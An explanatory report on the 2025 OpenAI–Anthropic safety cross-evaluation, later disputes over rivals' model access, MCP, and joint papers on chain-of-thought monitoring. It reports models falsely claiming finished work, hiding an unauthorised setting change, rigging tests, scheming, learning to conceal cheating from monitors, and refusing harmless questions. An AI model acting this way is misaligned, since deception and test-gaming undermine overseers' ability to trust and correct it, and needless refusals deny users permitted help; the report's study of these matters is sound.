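A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its maker forbids. OpenAI made roughly 1,200 attempts per model, using about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions. Reasoning models from both companies resisted most of them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced forbidden content more often. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of that gap to mistakes by the automated grader.

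The scoring method magnified the effect of such mistakes because the main score covers only the most harmful tenth of a model's replies, or about 120 out of 1,200. If all of a model's replies were harmless but the grader marked 12 of them as wholly harmful, the model would score 0.9 instead of 1. It would score 0.99 if all 1,200 replies counted.

In a gentler test, the model played a mathematics tutor who had to guide a student without giving away the answer. Both of OpenAI's reasoning models did well. Sonnet 4 without reasoning also did very well, and far outperformed Opus 4 with reasoning. More reasoning did not always make a model better at following instructions.

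The two companies' models differed most on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements but gave few correct answers. On one set of questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude, but also more false ones.

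On another set, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. In a hypothetical case, one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and answers 15 correctly and 15 wrongly, while another answers all 100, 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. Both have the same ratio, but the first makes far fewer errors and the second gives far more correct answers. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

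Some of Claude's refusals had little to do with uncertainty. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married, while Opus 4 named it correctly. Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of questions about music but only a third of those about history. OpenAI noted that current models answer almost all such questions correctly when they can search the web, so testing them without search was an artificial handicap.

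OpenAI's last group of tests concerned scheming, by which it meant lying, deliberate underperformance and similar conduct. It had worked with Apollo Research to build 13 simulated settings in which a model could gain by deceiving someone. In one, researchers gave a model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times per model and averaged the rates of scheming across the 13 settings. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest averages. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

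A model's average scheming rate doesn't show how its behaviour varied between settings. A model that schemed every time in one setting and never in the other 12 would average about 8 percent, the same as a model that schemed in 8 percent of runs in every setting. OpenAI therefore also counted the settings in which each model never or rarely schemed. Some models' written reasoning included remarks that they were probably in a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

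### Why the numbers do not rank the companies

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models, with good reason, since each had developed its tests on its own models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. OpenAI's testers had found the conversations about conflicting instructions by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. A different model may resist those prompts but fail on others that nobody tried.

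This kind of bias usually favours the other developer's models. Claude's narrow lead over o3 on conflicting instructions is weak evidence, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the test targeted the faults of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also built nearly all the scheming settings to trip up its own smaller reasoning models. Claude did no better on them than OpenAI's models did, which is less reassuring for Anthropic than it looks. Similarly, GPT-4.1 behaved about as badly as the Claude Sonnet models in scenarios written with Claude in mind, which is less reassuring for OpenAI than it looks.

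Anthropic's auditing software, by contrast, was a text-only system made for Claude, and it did not use OpenAI's method for letting a model operate tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-syntax errors in about 6 percent of all transcripts. Typically the model announced that it would use a tool and then ended its turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues believed that this made results from the most complicated tests, such as those for deception, harder to interpret, but had little effect on the results for misuse and sycophancy. They withheld the numbers for deception and self-preservation, partly because the auditor and the judge had both struggled with those scenarios.

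The software also did not preserve the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models from one turn to the next, so the models had to work out their plans again at each turn. This hindered them most in long tasks and may have made o3 and o4-mini look less capable than they were. It did not affect the blackmail scenarios, which lasted a single turn.

The graders also had weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, a landlord wanted help concealing a prejudice against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 instead listed a landlord's duties and lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but the grader failed it. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, which tended to redirect users instead of refusing bluntly. Anthropic's judge was a Claude model. It did not see the models' names, but it might still have scored replies that resembled its own more highly.

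Anthropic tested Claude with reasoning off in its main audit, while OpenAI usually left it on. OpenAI's models accept a separate layer of instructions from developers. Using it raised o3's score on the tutoring test above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75, but OpenAI left these results out of the comparison because Claude has no equivalent layer.

The most credible findings are those that went against the likely bias. Anthropic's first audit used a Claude auditor, a Claude judge and software built for Claude, and o3 still did about as well as the best Claude models or better. The finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weak is also fairly secure, because the two companies reached it using different methods.

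### What each company risked and withheld

Each company gave up little by granting access. It let the other test models that it already sold, and neither shared unreleased models or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival could have bought nearly the same access and run many of the same tests without asking. Relaxing the safeguards revealed more, since it showed a competitor how the models behaved with some of their protections removed.

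OpenAI also did not share its models' private reasoning, so Anthropic could not use any test that depended on reading it. OpenAI's report, by contrast, quotes passages of Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic probably revealed more because of how the two companies ordinarily sell their models, not as a special favour.

Publication was the larger risk because each company let a direct competitor report commercially unflattering findings about its models. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models that powered ChatGPT at the time and reported that two of them gave detailed help with dangerous requests. OpenAI reported the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models and quoted Opus 4's reasoning as it planned how to avoid admitting that it had changed a setting without permission.

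Each company also reported results unflattering to its own models. Anthropic found that o3 did as well as Claude or better on most of its tests, that Opus 4 was among the worst models for encouraging delusions, and that Opus 4 was the most likely to act as a whistleblower. OpenAI ranked Claude first at handling conflicting instructions, acknowledged that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than Claude, and published o3's reasoning as it prepared to claim falsely that it had completed an impossible task.

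The companies had already disclosed much of this, however. Anthropic had reported Claude's whistleblowing in the Claude 4 system card, and Anthropic's blackmail results, including those for OpenAI's models, came from its previously published research. OpenAI had described the vulnerability of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to jailbreaks in earlier system cards. Most of the new unfavorable findings about each company's models came from the other company.

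The timing also made the criticism less damaging, especially for OpenAI. By late August, OpenAI could answer almost every criticism by pointing to GPT-5, and it did so repeatedly in its report. It also cited Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that reasoning models were safer, which helped it sell GPT-5. Anthropic gained publicity for auditing tools that it was releasing to other researchers. These benefits reduced what each company sacrificed, though they don't make the exercise insincere.

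Reciprocity probably made it easier for both companies to take part. Each had unwelcome findings about the other, so neither could publish an unfair account without expecting one in return. In prisoner's dilemma terms, this reduced both the gain from cheating and the harm from being cheated. Giving a rival access without getting any in return would have shown more trust.

The arrangement also survived a commercial dispute. Between the tests and the publication, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, yet both reports appeared on the same day. This is only modest evidence against the prediction that commercial disputes will damage cooperation on safety, because the tests were already over and publishing finished work takes less goodwill than starting a new round.

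Outside researchers could check some of the results, because the models were publicly available and Anthropic was releasing several of its tests. But they could not repeat the work exactly, because the two companies had relaxed some filters for each other that still applied to everyone else.

### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its earlier models, hallucinated less and was harder to misuse. It credited part of the improvement in misuse resistance to a new training method called Safe Completions. The tests can hardly have caused much of this progress, because GPT-5 came out only weeks after they ended. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with its existing research priorities. It mainly gained outside confirmation from the exercise, along with some unfamiliar topics to test, such as whistleblowing.

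After the exercise, Anthropic tested its newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It had also changed the standing instructions of its products to curb sycophancy. Anthropic welcomed OpenAI's findings as new evidence about Claude's limitations and thought testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools. The exercise may have influenced both companies' work, but the public record does not show that either changed a model because of a particular finding by the other.

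The companies drew different lessons from the exercise. OpenAI hoped it would show a way to evaluate safety across the industry, and wanted developers to keep holding each other to account. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common software and standards would make later rounds easier. It saw a role there for independent bodies, such as the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes.

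Anthropic was pleased with the precedent but expected closely coordinated exercises to be only "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". Bowman and colleagues explained that these exercises took a lot of organising and often required expertise in a rival's models that the testers lacked. The tool-syntax errors are evidence of that lack of expertise. The researchers preferred to release tests openly so that any developer or outside evaluator could use them. Open release reaches more people and does not depend on good relations between two companies. But it does not oblige anyone to run the tests or publish a bad result, and it does not give testers access to models with relaxed safeguards.

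### The second agreement that nobody has confirmed

Neither company has published results from a second round, but they discussed holding one. The Information reported the talks on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary of that report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, the two companies and their lawyers had worked early in 2026 to complete a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Both companies declined to comment.

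*Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, added that the details came from one person with knowledge of the talks, and that the agreement excluded unreleased models. A contract would have been firmer than any arrangement described for 2025, but it too would have covered only released models. The proposed tests would therefore not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, in July 2026.

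Later reports disagree about what happened to the agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) treated the negotiations as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons, but relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage. SBS reported that the source did not know whether the companies had completed the agreement before the July incidents. SBS's account is the most cautious and the closest to the original. The talks reached the lawyers, but no public evidence shows that the agreement was signed.

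Ehsan suggested several reasons why such an agreement might fail. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and can also collect its outputs for distillation. There is also a legal risk, which Elon Musk raised when he proposed in September 2026 that rival developers review each other's models before release. If a company released a model after a competitor warned that it was dangerous, the warning could be used as evidence against the company in court. Ehsan inferred that only a rule binding everyone would work, because a company that stays out avoids creating such evidence.

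The objection about distillation is weaker than the one about liability, because the reported ban on keeping data would have reduced the danger and a rival can already study a model that is on public sale. Liability grows with the value of the test, since a serious warning is most useful shortly before a launch, when it is also most dangerous to ignore. That gives company lawyers a reason to prefer tests of models already on the market, and both the 2025 exercise and the proposed agreement covered only those.

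Competition law may be another obstacle. SBS noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust rules. None of these explanations comes from the people who negotiated the agreement, so the reason for its apparent failure remains unknown.

Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI had resumed some safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind by September 2026, but this is not evidence of a new cross-evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile begun to favour embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could be given access to unreleased models, which the exercise between rivals did not provide. Even so, Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen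 internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place within the companies in November.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October 2026, described negotiations over embedded evaluators in which OpenAI and Anthropic sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish. Both companies still feared exposing trade secrets to rivals, according to the report. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports but said that it normally removed confidential information. One proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would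 protect secrets but make it harder for testers to carry useful methods between companies.

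## Companies cutting off rivals' access to their models

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because each let the other buy API access, which either could withdraw. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was planning to buy the start-up. It withdrew OpenAI's access in July 2025 and xAI's in January 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought.

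All four disputes involved software that helps programmers write code. Most of the large developers sell such software. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules as competitors.

### What the contracts forbid

Developers' terms of service usually contain a competing-use clause, which forbids customers to use a model to build or train a rival product. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from trying to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and the ban expressly covers training competing AI models. The clause predates the disputes, and the terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for customers of Google's cloud contain the same ban, except for training that Anthropic expressly approves. These terms also forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or help anyone else break the rules.

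OpenAI's terms for business customers forbid using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's, which is narrower than Anthropic's clause covering competing products of any kind. Google's terms for the Gemini API also mainly cover competing models. xAI's terms resemble OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

The difference matters for a company that builds a code editor on someone else's model, because the editor may compete with the model maker's own coding tool even if the company never trains a model. OpenAI's wording seems to allow such an editor. Anthropic's wording, read literally, forbids it without approval, yet Anthropic sold Claude to Windsurf and Cursor while selling Claude Code itself. Because a literal reading would cover some of Anthropic's best customers, the company has a lot of freedom to decide when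 to enforce the clause.

The competing-use clauses also leave unclear whether a developer may benchmark a rival's model, which means running a standard set of questions or tasks through it to measure how well it performs. A developer that only publishes the scores has built nothing. But if its engineers use the scores to decide what to fix before their next launch, the rival's model has helped them improve a competing product, even though they copied none of its output. If they have the rival's model write some of the software, they have clearly used it to build a competing product.

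Safety tests raise the same difficulty, because a researcher who finds that a rival's model resists a certain kind of attack may learn how to train a better model. Anthropic thought that testing OpenAI's models, in an exercise both companies welcomed, had improved its own testing tools.

### Windsurf, June 2025

In the spring of 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, for about $3 billion. In early June Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to The State of AI. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers likely to stay. Windsurf's users could still use Claude by buying API access from Anthropic themselves.

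The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in particular, whereas Kaplan's remark about OpenAI does. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking its terms, and OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a licence to its technology. Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company a few days later. Press reports blamed the failure of OpenAI's bid partly on Microsoft, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology.

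When Cognition announced that it was buying Windsurf, it also said that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. Windsurf had lost that access six weeks earlier, when OpenAI was the likely buyer. Because the product had barely changed and Cognition, unlike OpenAI, trained no frontier model of its own, the reversal is strong evidence that ownership was the deciding factor.

### OpenAI, July 2025

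Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access on 29 July 2025. Wired first reported this on 1 August, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces part of its report. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

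Accounts differ on what OpenAI had been doing. Nulty's complaint about coding tools suggests that OpenAI's engineers were writing software with Claude's help. According to The American Bazaar, Wired also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, combined the two accounts, reporting that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5.

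OpenAI's reply addressed only the comparisons, which its spokesperson called "industry standard." The spokesperson also expressed disappointment at Anthropic's decision to cut off access, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Both companies may have been telling the truth, because OpenAI's staff could have both evaluated Claude and written code with it. Neither company published usage records, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each they did.

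Anthropic also said that it would keep OpenAI's access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". This exception covers much of what OpenAI said it had been doing, so Anthropic can hardly have objected to benchmarking itself. The State of AI later attributed the revocation to benchmarking, but that was OpenAI's account of the dispute.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude nine days before OpenAI launched GPT-5. The approaching launch may have made Anthropic less willing to help a rival. It may also have led OpenAI's engineers to use Claude heavily enough for Anthropic to notice.

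#### Whose access Anthropic revoked

The dispute arose after the cross-evaluation tests ended in early July and before the results were published on 27 August. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team from the one that had tested Claude, and only after the research was done, though some accounts say it cut off the testers themselves. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the research and the loss of access were unrelated.

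TechCrunch's version is more likely to be right because it fits the dates and Anthropic's promise to keep allowing access for safety evaluations. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. Zaremba had some reason to play down the quarrel, because he was promoting joint testing at the time, but the dates do not depend on his account. The confusion probably began with headlines that described Anthropic as cutting off all of OpenAI.

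#### Whether OpenAI used the exception

OpenAI continued to test Claude. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested. Anthropic had released that model on 5 August, a week after the cut-off, so OpenAI must have had some way to use it. OpenAI could have used an ordinary subscription, a cloud company's service or the exception to the cut-off.

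There is no comparable public evidence of safety tests, and neither company has described any that OpenAI ran on Claude under the exception after August 2025. In early 2026 their lawyers were discussing a binding agreement on such tests, which suggests that the companies did not think a statement to the press was enough of a basis for serious testing.

### xAI, January 2026

In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* credited the story to reporter Kylie Robison, who quoted an email from xAI co-founder Tony Wu. Wu told his staff that they would lose productivity but would now have to develop their own coding products and models. According to Storyboard18, he believed Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against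 all its major competitors.

The first reports relied on this one email, and Wu was in no position to confirm Anthropic's policy. Later reporting supports the claim that Anthropic cut off xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relayed an investigation by The Information in June 2026, reports that xAI spent months distilling Claude to train its coding models. After Anthropic revoked official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service called Blackbox AI.

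If that is true, Anthropic had a stronger case against xAI than against OpenAI, because its clause expressly forbids customers from training competing models. But nobody has shown that Anthropic knew about the distillation in January. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. He called this industry standard, the same phrase OpenAI had used about benchmarking.

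Anthropic does not appear to have offered xAI a safety exception like the one it offered OpenAI. There is also no public record of joint safety tests between Anthropic and xAI, so the dispute did not damage any known cooperation between them.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and that it was already training a model with Cursor. They released the model as Grok 4.5 in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). By the time the purchase closed on 14 August, Cursor was an OpenAI customer that had helped build a rival model.

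On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It would not supply any new models in the meantime, including Astra, its next major release. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing Musk's court admission about xAI and a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought it. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed cancellation only for a limited time after a change of ownership. The proposed date fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the window was probably 90 days.

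OpenAI praised Cursor's staff and did not accuse the company itself of breaking any terms. "It boils down to trust," the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux told reporters, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had relied on OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". He said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that he was trying to resolve the matter. Musk said he couldn't care less.

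Users could still have reached OpenAI's models in Cursor with API access they bought themselves or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cursor had little legal protection against being cut off, at least in Europe. The Next Web pointed out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider.

#### Why Anthropic stayed

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown responded to OpenAI's notice by promising more computing power to run Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI, which describes this as a reversal. Anthropic had previously cut off Windsurf because OpenAI might buy it, and had stopped xAI's engineers from using Claude through Cursor, but it was now expanding its service to an editor owned by xAI's parent company.

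Anthropic had commercial reasons for the change, since it could win the customers OpenAI was giving up and it needed SpaceX as a supplier. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had signed agreements to use SpaceX's computing power. It also reported that either side could end SpaceX's contract with another customer, the start-up Reflection, on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If Anthropic's contract has a similar provision, SpaceX could cut off its computing power, much as Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to its models. Nobody at Anthropic has publicly given this dependence on SpaceX as the reason for supporting Cursor, but it would explain why a policy against competitors did not extend to Cursor.

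#### The reversal

The cut-off never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

OpenAI reversed its plan to cut off SpaceX-owned Grok Build's access to its models, citing technical progress by both companies and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company had disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The public statements also do not explain how the protections work.

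In August OpenAI cited Astra's power as a reason for caution, and by December it was supplying Astra to a product that carried a rival model's name. The new protections may have solved the problem, and OpenAI may also have decided that it wanted the sales. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without seeing the contract.

The long notice probably helped. Windsurf had less than five days to respond to Anthropic, while SpaceX and OpenAI had 76 days before the deadline and then an extension. They used the time to negotiate, even though Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were bitter enemies and a jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI that May. A supplier that fears a breach can ask for better safeguards instead of cutting the customer off, if both sides have time to agree on them.

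### A shared standard that no company can withdraw

During the same period OpenAI came to rely on a piece of technology that Anthropic had created. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do.
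2. An AI application requests that list and passes it to its model.
3. The model picks an action, such as finding a free hour on Thursday, and the application sends the request to the server.
4. The server carries out the action and returns the result to the application, which gives it to the model.

Without a common standard, each application needs a separate connector for each tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 110.

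Altman announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would support MCP in its products, and the company continued to do so after the dispute over Claude that summer. In October OpenAI introduced a way to run other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, and built it on the protocol. In December Anthropic transferred MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the new body with Anthropic, and each contributed a project of its own.

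This cooperation was easy to keep up because both companies benefited. Anthropic's standard gained the support of its largest rival, and OpenAI gained access to tools that others had already connected. Neither had to reveal anything about its models. The cooperation is therefore little evidence of whether the companies would make sacrifices for safety.

OpenAI could safely build products on Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) because Anthropic had published it under an open licence and could not take it back. Transferring the protocol to a foundation also reduced Anthropic's control over future versions. A company that tests a rival's model has no such security, because the rival runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access at any time.

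### Whether safety testing depends on a rival's permission

Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access looks most like ordinary contract enforcement, because Anthropic named a breach and still allowed access for safety work. The same explanation fits the xAI case if Anthropic knew about the distillation, but it does not fit Windsurf or Cursor, since neither supplier accused its customer of a breach. Both suppliers objected to the company that owned the customer or was about to own it. Suppliers may generally choose their customers, but choosing them by their owners is commercial strategy rather than enforcement of a competing-use clause.

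Anthropic granted OpenAI's safety access in a statement to a journalist. It published no definition of a safety evaluation and did not promise notice before any change, so it was unclear whether many tests qualified. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures a danger, but it also measures programming skill, and a rival could use the results to improve its own coding product. Under the exception as announced, Anthropic would decide whether such a test was allowed.

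Open testing depends on a rival's permission more than secret copying does. A blocked company can often reach a rival's model by other routes, as xAI's engineers reportedly did, but such access is of little use to a safety team. Researchers who publish their findings have to explain how they obtained them, and few company lawyers would approve a paper based on access that broke a competitor's terms. The 2025 exercise also required each company to relax some of the filters around its models, which only that company could do.

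The dispute over Claude did less damage than game theory might suggest. Within about half a year, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a firmer testing agreement. They have not published a second round of results, but no public evidence links this to the dispute.

One likely reason is that different people handled the two matters. Zaremba and Carlini both spoke in favour of further access while their employers were at odds over coding tools. Another is that Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the exception, since it could still block the use that threatened its business. A company would have a much stronger reason to refuse access if a safety test might delay a launch or drive away customers, and there is no public example of rivals keeping access open in that situation.

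Anthropic could make its exception for safety testing more dependable by writing it into its commercial terms, defining the testing it covers and setting a minimum notice period. OpenAI's contract with Cursor restricted when OpenAI could cancel, which protected Cursor more than a press statement protected OpenAI's safety researchers. The supplier could still refuse to renew such a contract. Only a legal duty to give qualified testers access would remove the need for a competitor's consent.

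## Papers and open letters signed by staff of rival companies

Researchers at rival developers kept writing papers together while their employers argued over access to models. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint paper two weeks before Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. That October, researchers from both companies and Google DeepMind published *The Attacker Moves Second*, on how well defences protect language models from attack. Employees of competing developers have also signed open letters together since 2023.

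A signature usually commits only the person who signs. How much the signatures reveal about a company depends on how senior the signers were, how much they asked for and what their employer did afterwards.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) all had authors from rival companies. The table counts the papers' authors by the employers they listed.

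| | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2023 | July 2023 | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Microsoft, Amazon or Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| All authors | 21 | 24 | 41 |

Nobody from xAI signed any of the three.

### Two papers from 2023

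Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance by helping to build a weapon, and whether it tended to do so. They asked developers to fund research on such tests, adopt internal rules for acting on the results, give outside researchers access and educate policymakers. They also wanted developers to delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough.

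They also considered what rivals should tell each other. A company that learns how capable a competitor's next model is may rush its own release and spend less time on safety, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found in their model of a race. They suggested one possible policy, in which developers would report serious alignment problems to each other promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only above a high threshold and withhold details until release. A company whose model had learned to deceive its testers would then warn its rivals at once, without telling them how well the model wrote software.

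Within a year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks that relied on tests of dangerous capabilities. The paper may have helped, but it partly described existing practice. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the non-profit ARC Evals had tested whether the models could spread on their own. Reporting to rivals took longer, and the Frontier Model Forum did not announce its agreement to share warnings until March 2025.

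Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation by companies was unlikely to be enough. They proposed official safety standards, a requirement for developers to register and report their work on frontier models, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. Licensing could delay products at the companies where some of them worked, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had himself proposed it to the US Senate two months before the paper was published. According to a note on the paper's first page, the co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their participation did not imply endorsement by their employers.

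The companies' later positions on legislation did not match their staff's involvement in the paper. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill even though four of its staff had co-written the paper, while Anthropic, which had no staff among the authors, was more favourable. Opposing the bill did not necessarily mean opposing regulation in general.

### Why readable reasoning helps safety

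The 2025 paper was about the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers from bottom to top. A result from a high layer cannot return to a lower one within the same pass, so the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them on the next pass. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, and a teacher can check their written work to see how they did it.

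Korbak and colleagues inferred that a model has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task is hard enough. People can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to, and training could remove this tendency.

A second program, called a monitor, can read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a coding agent a partly finished program and told it to make all the tests pass. The agent sometimes tried to rig the tests instead, and a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions was very good at catching it. In such experiments, the reasoning often contains open statements of intent, such as "Let's hack".

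Monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss dangerous behavior, because the model may write down only the harmless part and some dangerous acts need little thought. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended using monitoring alongside other safety methods, and warned that developers could easily lose the ability to do it.

One danger comes from reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model mentions a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Even if the grader sees only the final answer, long training may push the reasoning away from ordinary language, because the model isn't rewarded for keeping it readable. A new architecture could also let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

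### What the 2025 paper asked of developers

The paper's two lead authors worked outside the companies, at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one from each. The other signers included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They signed as individuals, but people in such positions influence how their companies train models.

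Korbak and colleagues made three requests of frontier developers:

1. Develop standard tests of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards once credible tests exist.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The third request left developers a lot of freedom. A company could return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor, or accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a much better-behaved model. If it released a model with an architecture that hid the reasoning, it should explain that decision in the system card. The paper did not ask for a firm promise to keep reasoning readable, on the grounds that this might rule out better safety methods.

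### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Other researchers soon took up the first request. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered an inexpensive test in which an ordinary language model rates whether the reasoning is understandable and complete enough to follow.

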